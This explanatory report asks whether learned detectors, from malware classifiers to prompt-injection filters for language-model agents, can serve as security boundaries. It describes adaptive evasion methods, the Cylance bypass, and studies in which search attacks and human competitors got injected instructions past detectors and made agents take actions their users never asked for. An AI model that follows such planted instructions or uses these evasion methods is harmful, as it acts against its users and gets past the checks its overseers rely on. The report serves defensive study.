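# Learned detectors as security controls against adaptive adversaries

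## What learned detectors, security boundaries and adaptive attackers are

A learned detector is a model trained on examples to label an input harmful or harmless. Antivirus companies run such models on files, network operators on traffic to spot intruders, mail providers on incoming messages, and language model companies on users' prompts and the models' answers. A large part of the reason they use trained models is the volume of inputs to check. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, cite a count by the security company Kaspersky of more than 33 million unique malicious files in 2020. In the older method, analysts extract a signature, a telltale pattern, from each known malicious file. This is slow, and an attacker can defeat the signature by encrypting or repacking the file. A trained model can sometimes flag a file that no analyst has seen.

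Attackers study detectors and change what they send in response. Security engineers and machine-learning researchers disagree about how useful a detector remains once attackers adapt. Some of the disagreement, though not most of it, comes from using the same words for different things.

### How a learned detector works

Software first turns the file or message into a list of numbers, the feature vector. A classification function turns the vector into a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the detector flags the input if the score reaches a threshold, τ. In symbols, a file z has feature vector x = φ(z) and score f(z), and the detector flags z when f(z) ≥ τ. Training adjusts the function's weights to minimize its average error on labelled examples.

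Li and colleagues give two contrasting examples. Drebin, a much-studied detector for Android apps, uses features that people chose, such as a 1 or a 0 for each permission the app requests, each sensitive system call in its code and each network address. MalConv, a neural network for Windows programs, learns its own features from the raw bytes. In both cases the score measures resemblance to past examples, which is related to harm but not the same as harm.

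Choosing a threshold means trading false alarms against missed detections. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 3.2 million files over 64 weeks, turned each into a vector of up to 2,568 numbers, trained a classifier on the first 52 weeks and tested it on the last 12. With the threshold set so that the classifier flagged 1% of the benign files, it flagged 94.48% of the malicious ones. The confusion table below shows the counts those rates imply for the test set.

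| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 286,274 | 16,726 | 303,000 |
| Benign files | 3,030 | 299,970 | 303,000 |

The detection rate is the flagged share of the top row, and the false positive rate is the flagged share of the bottom row. Lowering the threshold raises both. Many malware detection tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1%, according to Joyce and colleagues. Here, that would mean flagging at most 303 of the benign files and missing more malicious files than the 16,726 missed at the current threshold. Half of the test files are malicious, a far higher share than on any office network. Where attacks are rare, even a 1% false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

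### Security boundaries and defence in depth

A security boundary is a control that the rest of a system relies on to stop every attack of a stated kind, so any bypass counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft uses this concept in its rules for handling reported flaws, published in *Microsoft Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* and last revised in October 2024. If a flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough, Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance. Otherwise, by default, it considers the flaw for a later version of Windows.

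Microsoft's criteria list ten boundaries. One separates ordinary programs from the kernel, the core of the operating system, and another prevents one virtual machine from accessing the code and data of others. Each boundary has a goal stated in absolute terms, such as that an unauthorised process cannot tamper with another's data. By default, anything Microsoft has not named as a boundary does not count as one.

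Defence in depth means using several imperfect controls together without relying on any one of them. Microsoft lists sixteen defence-in-depth features, including address space layout randomisation, which shuffles the positions of code and data in memory so that an attacker cannot predict them. Microsoft does not promise to fix a bypass of these features, reasoning that the attacker would still need a flaw in a security boundary, or another technique such as tricking the user, to do damage. It still values the features enough to pay bounties for reports on many of them.

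The antivirus scanner built into Windows is in none of the tables, so under the default rule it is not a boundary. Of the features Microsoft does commit to fixing, Windows Hello's biometric sign-in is probably the closest to a learned detector, since face and fingerprint matching also compare a score with a threshold. Microsoft classes it as a security feature, one step away from a boundary, but still treats spoofing it as a vulnerability.

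Microsoft classes User Account Control, the prompt that asks for consent before a program makes system-wide changes, as defence in depth. Its planned successor, Administrator protection, uses a separate hidden account to issue a fresh administrator token (the credential that carries the extra rights) for each elevated task, and destroys the token when the task ends. In its documentation, Microsoft calls this a new security boundary and commits to fixing any reported security bug in it. In its announcement, it warns readers not to confuse the feature with User Account Control. Google Project Zero (2026), a team that hunts for unknown flaws in widely used software, reported nine ways around the new boundary, all of which Microsoft has since fixed. A control with such holes still counts as a boundary because each hole is a defect whose cause engineers can find and fix, and because the vendor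 owes users that fix.

The trusted computing base of a system is the set of parts whose failure breaks the system's security. Engineers try to keep it small because every part of it has to work correctly. In Windows it includes the administrators, who can switch off security features and uninstall updates, so Microsoft does not treat the line between administrator and kernel as a security boundary.

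A detector is part of the trusted computing base if no other control limits the harm when it misses an attack, whatever its designers call it. For example, an attacker may plant text in an email to make a language-model assistant that reads the user's mail follow the attacker's instructions, which is known as prompt injection. If the assistant may send any file to anyone so long as a filter finds nothing suspicious in the mail, the filter is part of the trusted computing base, and one miss can leak a file. The same miss matters much less if ordinary code prevents the assistant from sending files outside the company.

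### The adaptive attacker

An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. The kind of attack at issue here is evasion, in which the attacker changes a harmful input so that the detector passes it but it still does its harm. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge, and *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2018 survey of the field, uses much the same scheme.

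A detector's usefulness depends partly on the attacker's goal. An attacker who needs one particular program to reach one particular victim has a harder task than a criminal who sends ten thousand variants and needs only one to get through. At the same detection rate, a detector might be quite useful against the first and nearly useless against the second.

Biggio and Roli list what an attacker might know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attacker with white-box access has all of these and can calculate which changes to an input lower the detector's score fastest. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, but can still make this calculation on a substitute model trained on similar data. In this transfer attack, the attacker builds an evasion against the substitute and tries it on the real detector. Biggio and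 Roli also doubt that anyone attacks with zero knowledge. A person trying to get malware past a scanner knows that it is a malware scanner, and needs some idea of whether it inspects a program's code or its behaviour, because otherwise the changes will have no effect.

Feedback is the information an attacker gets back after each try. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes black-box settings where the attacker sees the model's scores from those where only the final output is visible. An attacker who sees scores can tell when a change helped a little, while one who sees only the verdict learns nothing until the input crosses the threshold. If a mail filter silently drops a message, the attacker may not even learn the verdict.

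An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt independently got through at the 5.5% miss rate in the table above, the attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success after 12 attempts and a 94% chance after 50. Real attempts are not independent. Variants of a single file tend to fail together, which helps the defender, but an attacker who learns from each failure does better than one who repeats blindly. Some automated methods need many attempts. Nasr and colleagues describe one that makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to tune a short piece of text against a language model. A service that closes accounts after a handful of flagged prompts makes such a search harder, unless the attacker can run it on a substitute model.

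In deciding how much of this knowledge to assume an attacker has, defenders traditionally follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which says that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about its design except the key. It is named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote on military ciphers in 1883. Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker has a large computing budget. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day is not hard to break in the way a cipher is.

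Kerckhoffs's principle fits detectors less neatly than ciphers. A cipher has a key, which is short, random and easy to replace, whereas a detector's nearest equivalent is its parameters, which a substitute model can approximate. Secrecy also gives detectors some protection in practice. Li and colleagues conclude from the malware literature that transfer attacks depend heavily on knowing the defender's features, and they recommend keeping those features secret, for instance by randomising them. This advice is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle if the principle is treated as a rule for testing. A white-box test gives the worst case, and any further protection from secrecy may disappear with a leak or a patient attacker.

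### Why accuracy on a fixed test set is weak evidence

A static evaluation tests a detector on a fixed set of attacks collected beforehand. Its result carries over to new inputs if they come from the same distribution as the test attacks, which Li and colleagues call a strong assumption. The assumption tends to fail in security because, as Cavallaro (2023) said in a keynote talk, *Trustworthy AI… for Systems Security*, a new detection system triggers an immediate response, and that response shifts the data. For example, spammers began putting their text inside images in 2005, after filters had learned to detect spam by its wording.

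Let A(z) be the set of all versions of a harmful file z that the attacker can make and that still do the harm.

- Static detection rate: the share of files z for which f(z) ≥ τ.
- Detection rate against an attacker who can search all of A(z): the share of files z for which f(z′) ≥ τ for *every* z′ in A(z).

The static rate depends on the files attackers sent in the past, while the worst-case rate depends on the lowest-scoring file they could make. A detector can have a static rate of 99% and a worst-case rate close to zero. The worst-case rate can never be the higher of the two, because A(z) includes z itself. Real attackers search only part of A(z), so a deployed detector's actual detection rate lies somewhere between the two.

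Joyce and colleagues tested a classifier on malware that other detectors had missed at first. This was a milder test than an adaptive attack, because nobody had built the files to defeat this particular classifier. The test used 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal had initially flagged, but that enough of them flagged a month or more later to count as malicious. The chance that the classifier scored a random malicious file above a random benign one was 0.9969 on the ordinary test set and 0.9542 when these files replaced the ordinary malware. The share of pairs in the wrong order thus rose about fifteenfold, from 0.3% to 4.6%. The area under the precision-recall curve, another common measure, fell from 0.9971 to 0.5722, although part of that drop comes from malware being much rarer in the second test.

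Attacks built to defeat a defence succeed far more often. Nasr and colleagues bypassed twelve published defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers reported near-zero attack success for the majority. A static test also doesn't reliably rank detectors. Biggio and Roli point out that the more accurate of two classifiers may lose its accuracy faster as attacks get stronger, so a buyer who looks only at the benchmark could pick the wrong one.

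### Feature space and problem space

Under the definition of A(z), the altered file must still do its harm, but much of the early research ignored this condition. An attack in feature space changes the vector x, while an attack in problem space changes the actual file or message. For photographs the two are nearly the same, because the features are the pixels and an attacker can alter each one freely. For software they differ. Deleting a permission from an Android app's vector is trivial, but deleting it from the app's manifest can make the app fail when it runs.

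Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, worked out the relation between the two. The mapping φ from files to vectors generally has no inverse, so a vector that would fool the detector may correspond to no working program. Any real attack has to respect four constraints:

- the transformations available to the attacker, who may be able to add code but not safely remove it;
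- preserved semantics, meaning that the program still does what it did;
- plausibility to a person who inspects it;
- robustness to preprocessing, such as a tool that strips out code that never runs.

Meeting these constraints has side effects. An attacker who adds a system call to move the vector from x to x + δ must also add valid parameters and whatever the call depends on, and each addition may switch on further features. The result is x + δ + η. The attacker did not choose the shift η and usually cannot compute it in advance, and it may raise or lower the score.

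Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack exists only if a feature-space attack exists within the corresponding limits. A detector that withstood every permitted change to the vector would therefore be safe from real files too, but fooling a detector by editing vectors does not show that anyone could build working malware to match. The constraints on real files also offer limited protection. Working with a collection of about 170,000 Android apps, the same researchers automatically produced working apps that evaded Drebin and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app on average.

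An attacker can change text more freely than software, because a prompt has no manifest to break and a request can be worded in many ways without changing its meaning. The attack must still work, however, and it fails if the prompt is so heavily disguised that the language model no longer gives a useful answer.

### Four views and what divides them

One view is that a learned detector cannot be a security boundary, because an attacker who keeps searching will find an input it misses, so the system has to stay secure when the detector fails. Many people who run security operations think the detector should sort work for human analysts, putting the likeliest attacks at the top of the queue, and they expect some evasion. Others argue on economic grounds that even incomplete robustness is worthwhile, because each evasion then takes more money, time, skill or access, or leaves the attacker with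 a less effective attack. The most ambitious view is that a well-built classifier can block a narrow class of severe misuse, especially when placed in front of a language model.

A person could consistently hold the first three views, but the first and the last conflict sharply. Which view is right for a given system depends largely on whether anyone can prove that a detector withstands the changes an attacker would actually make, whether real attackers adapt to the detector or go around it, and whether another control, such as a permission check in ordinary code, could do the same job without a learned score.

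## The view that a learned detector cannot be a security boundary

Several of the researchers who have broken the most defences think nobody should rely on a learned detector as a security boundary. They accept that detectors catch many attacks, but they object to systems in which a detector is the only protection and a single missed input can do serious damage.

### Average-case training, worst-case attackers

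The argument starts from the order in which the defender and attacker move. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, thinks that papers he co-wrote had broken more of the published defences for image classifiers than everyone else's papers combined. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, he says that "the attacker goes second". The defender has to commit to a scheme, and Carlini can then spend six months attacking it, using anything the field has learned since. He therefore doesn't need one attack that works against every possible defence, which he says would probably be hard to write. He also says that some correct defence almost certainly exists.

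The attacker also needs only one success. Carlini says that image classifiers trained to resist attack usually still classify 50% to 70% of attacked images correctly, which is a good research result. But even at 70% accuracy, an attacker who makes four independent attempts has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once.

Better training raises a detector's static detection rate, but that rate is an average over test examples. A detector can score 99% while mislabelling large regions of possible inputs, as long as few test examples fall there. An attacker will search for those regions, so a security boundary is only as good as its worst-case detection rate. The search can be quick. Carlini estimates that a thorough automated attack on an image classifier takes about a thousand steps, or a minute or two of computing. On a language model, where the attacker has to swap whole words or word fragments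 instead of nudging pixels, it takes more like an hour or two.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, argued in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022) that a solution that works 99% of the time is no good in security, because attackers will find the 1% gap. He compares filters with the standard fix for SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for, say, a name. Programmers can stop this with parameterised queries, which pass the name separately so that the database engine never treats it as a command. In a later post, Willison grants that he might make a mistake with a parameterised query, but says that once somebody reports it he can fix it and be back at 100%. But someone who patches a learned filter with more training doesn't know what else it still misses.

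Prompt injection may never have a fix equivalent to the one for SQL injection, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation, but a language model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Detectors, special training and markers around untrusted text all try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. He is especially wary of filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword a request endlessly, and he tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He advises designers to assume that attackers can fool the model and to use ordinary code to limit what it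 can then do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he thinks it may be a poor use of a language model.

A defender could try to close the gaps with a stricter filter, but it would also block legitimate input from honest users. Willison recalls that early web forums stripped out anything resembling an HTML tag to stop attackers from planting scripts, which made the forums useless for discussing HTML. A translation service that blocks suspected injections would likewise refuse to translate an article about prompt injection.

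### What retries do to a 99% filter

If each attempt gets past a filter with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a filter that stops 99% of attempts, p is 0.01. The attacker's chance of getting through at least once in n tries is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 50% for 69 tries, 63% for 100, and 95% for 300. If the filter stops 99.9%, a 50% chance takes 693 tries, so cutting the miss rate tenfold forces the attacker to make about ten times as many attempts. That matters much more when the attacker is a person typing by hand than when it is a program.

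*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) does a similar calculation for 90 attempts and warns that the formula may not hold for adaptive attacks or for requests that vary in difficulty. These two complications have opposite effects on the estimate.

Differences in difficulty between requests help the defender. Suppose a filter misses 1% of attempts overall because it always misses one harmful request in a hundred and never misses the other ninety-nine. An attacker who wants one of the ninety-nine then fails however often they try. Smaller differences help less. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats each request's success rate as a draw from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters, α and β. Under that assumption, the average chance of failing n times in a row eventually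 shrinks as a power law, n^(−α), far more slowly than the exponential decline in the simple formula. With α = 0.5 and β = 49.5, the average miss rate is still 1%, but the attacker's average chance of succeeding at least once is about 43% after 100 tries and 62% after 300. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that real attack data follow a clean power law, though it accepts that averaging over requests with different success rates produces something close to one.

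Measurements on language models show the same flattening. They test a model's own resistance to injections rather than a separate detector, but the same arithmetic applies to detectors too. The Decoder reported in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* that the security firm Gray Swan found a single strong injection got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, it would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

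An attacker also gains nothing by resending a blocked message unchanged if the filter always gives the same message the same score. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that in automated attacks that sample many versions of a prompt, the number of tries matters only if the tries differ, which requires some randomness in the prompts, the target or the defence.

The simple formula understates the danger from an attacker who learns from failures, because p rises as they learn. It understates the danger even more once anyone succeeds, because a bypass that works on one copy of a fixed detector will usually work on every other copy, and the next attacker may need only one try. The formula probably overstates the risk from a single attacker with a difficult request and no feedback, but understates the risk to a widely used product that many people probe and discuss.

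### Broken defences before language models

Confidence in this view comes largely from a record of failures that began with image classifiers. Researchers found that slightly altering a picture could make a classifier mislabel it, and others proposed detectors to flag the altered pictures. In 2017 Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten of these detection methods. They showed that an attacker can fool a classifier and its detector at the same time by searching for a picture that the classifier mislabels and the detector doesn't flag.

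In 2018, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explained many of the later failures in a paper on what they called obfuscated gradients. The usual attack follows the gradient, the calculation that shows which small changes to the picture would most affect the model's output. Some defences only disrupted this calculation, so standard attacks failed even though pictures that could fool the model still existed. Carlini describes a more recent case in his interview, a defence published at a leading security conference under which the gradients came out as exactly zero. He took an hour or two to work out why, correct for it and break the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke another set of defences in 2020. Reviewing this work, Nasr and colleagues conclude that variants of known, simple attacks regularly break defences from the top conferences. The one exception they name is to generate fresh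 attacks throughout training and train the model against them, which gives meaningful robustness, but only to the kinds of attack that the training covers.

In 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber discovered that a commercial antivirus scanner sold by Cylance, which used a neural network to classify programs, was strongly biased in favour of a popular video game. Cylance's programmers had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps to avoid false alarms, according to SC Media. Adding harmless text from the game to known malware was often enough to change the verdict, without rewriting the malware. Skylight reported, in an account reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that this worked on all of the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives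 the reported success rate as about 85% and the rate in Cylance's own tests as 50%. Cylance disputed the label "universal bypass", but even with a 50% success rate an attacker would need little effort.

Cylance learned of the flaw on 18 July and was sending customers an automatic patch by 21 July. The patch removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering, and changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight. The CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for reports of software flaws, thought this would stop the specific trick and make similar ones harder to find. But it expected no easy fix for the underlying weakness, and thought the remaining features almost certainly left attackers enough room to evade detection. It inferred this from fields such as face recognition, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program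 files would constrain attackers more. That same year, Pierazzi and colleagues evaded Drebin with working Android apps, which suggests that the structure often doesn't constrain attackers enough.

Microsoft could fix each hole in Administrator protection at its cause. Cylance also removed one cause of bypasses, but could not show that it had eliminated the whole class.

### *The Attacker Moves Second*

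Carlini and Florian Tramèr, of ETH Zürich, took the same approach to language models in their October 2025 study with Milad Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They attacked twelve defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get answers that a model should refuse. The four kinds of defence add instructions to the prompt, train the model on known attacks, place a separate detector before or after the model, or run a hidden test that an injected instruction would disturb.

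All the attacks follow one loop. The attacker proposes a text, scores how well it worked, keeps the most promising candidates and uses them to propose better ones. There were four versions:

- Gradient-based attacks calculate which word changes would help most. Nasr and colleagues consider these unreliable on text and used them against only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks. The model read the methods section of the paper describing each defence, and had 32 sessions of five rounds for each sample.
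- Search uses a language model to rewrite earlier attempts, while a second model grades the results from 1 to 10. It stopped after 800 queries per scenario.
- In a public competition with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 people wrote injections by hand, and could watch the target's reasoning and actions after each try.

Defences based on prompts or training failed almost completely. Against two of the prompting methods, standard static attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The success rate against one model trained to resist injections rose from 2% to 96%. Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time on a dummy task and looks for actions that appear in both runs. The search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any knowledge of its design and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Keeping the design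 secret therefore helped, but not nearly enough to make MELON a security boundary.

The four stand-alone detectors were Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Model Armor's design is proprietary, and the others are small language models fine-tuned on ordinary text and known attacks. Each guarded an agent, meaning a language model that takes actions with software tools, in AgentDojo, a simulated office with email, calendars and files. The attacker's text sat in data that the agent read. After every attempt, the search program received the detector's confidence score as well as its verdict. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent:

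| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack success | Search attack success | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Nasr and colleagues summarise this as above 90% for three detectors and 71% for PIGuard, although their detailed figures put Protect AI and Model Armor at exactly 90%. In the static column, PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the success of a stock attack that anyone could copy from the benchmark, so the adaptive attack is only part of the reason they did badly.

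The first column shows that the agent completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks with Protect AI or PIGuard as it did with no detector. PromptGuard barely reduced task completion, but it stopped almost no injections. Many of the successful injections read like routine office notes, such as a reminder or a new company policy, and gave no sign of trying to override the user. A detector that sees such a note out of context can't flag it without also flagging many genuine notes. PIGuard did best against the search, but Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether any of this partial resistance would remain if someone tuned the detectors to a false positive rate that users would accept.

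As a group, people did better than the automated search. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both tried, which covered detectors and other defences, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the search got a single run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

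The competition's success rates per submission are harder to interpret. In the PromptGuard challenge, submissions succeeded more often with the detector than without it for five of the six model configurations. This is probably because different people submitted different numbers of good and bad attempts to each challenge, or carried over what they had learned, rather than because the detector helped the attackers. Nasr and colleagues warn that inexperienced participants and repeated submissions can lower these averages.

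### Later tests and replies

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) comes closest to repeating the 2025 study on detectors. Its attacker knew everything about the detector and optimised prompts to get a harmful answer and a low detection score at once. Detection rates fell to near zero, and harmless prompts that looked malicious increased false positives. Both findings match the 2025 study, although the attacker had even more access here.

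Other tests found that adaptive attacks weakened defences less. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on several defences for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The strongest static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. On a Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. These increases are much smaller than a jump from near zero to over 90%, but it is hard to tell whether the defences were stronger or the attackers weaker.

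*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. In more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary application code, which inspected each response before delivery, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Guarding a known secret is an easy case for such a check because the designer knows in advance what to block.

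The most serious challenge to the argument is that language models have become much better at ignoring injections by themselves. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by Gray Swan in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Participants broke all thirteen models, but the success rate ranged from 8.5% down to 0.5%. By July, attacks on Claude Opus 5 in a Gray Swan test succeeded within 15 attempts in only 2.0% of cases, compared with 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*). Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent recorded no successful attack in 129 scenarios, The Decoder reported in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The security writer Bruce Schneier still holds that preventing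 prompt injection is impossible in the general case, but he grants that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

Willison (2026) also accepts that this training seems to make attacks much harder. He still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail. His caution is statistically sound. If 6,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 0.05%, but that estimate applies only to attempts of the same kind by attackers of the same skill.

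*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, shows how much the attacker's skill can matter. It used sixteen attacking agents in eight teams, which shared notes and rankings of their best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the attackers tried to make the target take a harmless but unrelated action, such as recording someone's blood pressure while the user was booking a tutor, so the target couldn't rely on recognising obvious malice. When the attacking agents ran on any of three smaller Gemini models, the strongest target, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in all 100 scenarios for 150 queries. When they ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, the target resisted in 87 scenarios after 150 queries and 66 after the full budget of 320. A tester with only the smaller models might have concluded that the target was secure.

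Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's filters outside the model for these tests, so the figures don't measure detectors. In a side experiment, they left the filters on and attacked an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, with a different attacker, which succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries. That is too few queries to show how well the filters would resist a longer search.

Another reply is to combine signals that work by different mechanisms, so that an attacker has to evade all of them at once. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes this, and accepts that making a single detector 10% stronger on a fixed benchmark usually does little against adaptive attackers. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks got through combinations of detectors as well. Detectors trained on similar examples probably miss many of the same attacks, so a more varied combination could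 do better. But an attacker can search for an input that satisfies several conditions, as Carlini and Wagner did with images in 2017, so the benefit of variety depends on how much harder each extra condition makes the search.

### How far the argument reaches

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power, as well as feedback that someone who emails an injection to a stranger's assistant will rarely get. They said they were not studying how hard each defence is to break. The published success rates are therefore poor forecasts of how often a detector would miss attacks in daily use.

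Still, conditions that favoured the attackers don't fully explain the results. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search needed between 21 and 46 queries to get past a detector, far fewer than a simple program could send. The human participants did not know which defences they faced, or whether there were any. They could watch the agent work, which real attackers often can't, but an attacker could get a similar view by running their own copy of a commercial product.

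In the same data, some detectors helped. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the search succeeded 75% of the time with no detector, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues call detectors a "useful—but limited" component of a broader defence, because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. One can accept this and still deny that detectors are security boundaries. A company that faces mostly copied attacks could get a good deal of protection from a detector that an expert attacker such as Carlini would quickly break.

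Many applications don't need a security boundary at this point. Willison concedes that 95% may be good enough for some of them, and that it hardly matters if a user types something malicious and privately gets a strange answer. His standard applies where the text comes from strangers and the model's output can trigger actions. In those cases, he and David C both prefer to limit what the system can do. The 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues offers some indirect support for this approach. They left out designs in which the agent commits to a plan before reading any untrusted data, because their attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios. They add that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks.

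A record of broken defences also doesn't prove that every future detector will break. Impossibility theorems exist, but they depend on assumptions that need separate examination. Developers of classifiers for a few narrow kinds of severe misuse believe their case is different. Most of the broken defences tried to cover a very broad range of attacks, but a detector with a narrower job might leave an attacker fewer ways to rephrase a request and still get a useful answer.

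Defenders can also sometimes move after the attacker. Carlini notes that someone who plants malicious text on the web to corrupt a future model's training data has to move first, and the developer can then choose a defence. In evasion, a company that runs its detector as an online service can respond after an attack, as Cylance did within three days. Carlini thinks deep learning may be impossible to secure, in which case defenders would have to keep their designs secret and change them faster than attackers can find the flaws. He thinks we could potentially live in a world that relies on secrecy and speed, but he would much prefer defences that survive open scrutiny, as good ciphers have. Defenders have to notice probing to respond in time, so David C recommends logging what the model reads, writes and does. An attacker will probably need several tries to hone an attack, and the failed ones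 can reveal it.

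## The view that detectors should sort work for analysts

David C's advice to log what a system does only helps if somebody reads the logs, and most organisations collect far more than their staff can read. In a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's networks and computers for intrusions, analysts review alerts, which are events that a rule or detector has marked as suspicious. They close the alerts that look harmless and pass the rest on for deeper investigation. Supporters of using learned detectors for this triage accept that some attacks will evade them, because a detector that removes or ranks most events still saves analysts a lot of time.

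### Where the analysts' time goes

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the alert load at the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. One network monitoring tool there raised 115.6 million alerts in a little over four years, or between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. To read every alert, each of the SOC's nine members would have had to read about 2,700 even on a quiet day. About 0.01% of the alerts were connected with a successful attack, and at least 27% came from failed attempts. Failed attempts thus produced more than two thousand times as many alerts as successful attacks, which supports the premise that most hostile traffic is unsophisticated, at least on a research network that accepts connections from around the world.

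In *Machine learning meets malware, with Caleb Fenton*, Fenton, co-founder of the security start-up Delphos Labs, told Patrick McKenzie that taking a program apart to learn what it does has been "too difficult, too costly, too slow, too expensive" to do for every file, so antivirus products answer the narrower question of whether a file is bad. A small company that finds malware on a laptop can wipe the machine, he says, but a large company or a government needs to know whether the attackers are still inside and what they took. Only a person, or lately perhaps a language model, can answer that, and few people can do it well.

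In an interview for TWIML AI's *Fighting Malware with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Edward Raff, a malware researcher at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, says he helps clients work out which of their models an attacker might really target, such as a bank's fraud detector, and concentrate on protecting those. "Let's not panic and think that everything's under attack all the time", he says. He also objects to studies that give the attacker the defender's own training data. In his team's experiments, transfer attacks generally succeeded less often when the substitute model had less data in common with the target, though the pattern was irregular. Raff was discussing where to spend money on robustness, so his remarks don't directly support using detectors for triage. But if most inputs come from people who never study the detector, its static detection rate is a fair guide to how it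 will handle most inputs.

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, took a similar position on network intrusion detection. They thought exploiting a particular learned model's quirks takes considerable skill and time, and that most attackers go after whatever they find vulnerable instead of a chosen victim. They concluded that the risk of a sophisticated evasion is small in many environments. Attack tools have become much easier to use since 2010, so that conclusion needs fresh evidence.

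### The base-rate calculation

How much a detector helps analysts depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Let b be the share of events that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The chance that an alert is a real attack is then

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates unless f is tiny too. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson worked this out for a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% are. The detection rate has much less effect, since lowering it from 100% to 70% at the lower false alarm rate only reduces the share of real alarms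 from 66% to 58%.

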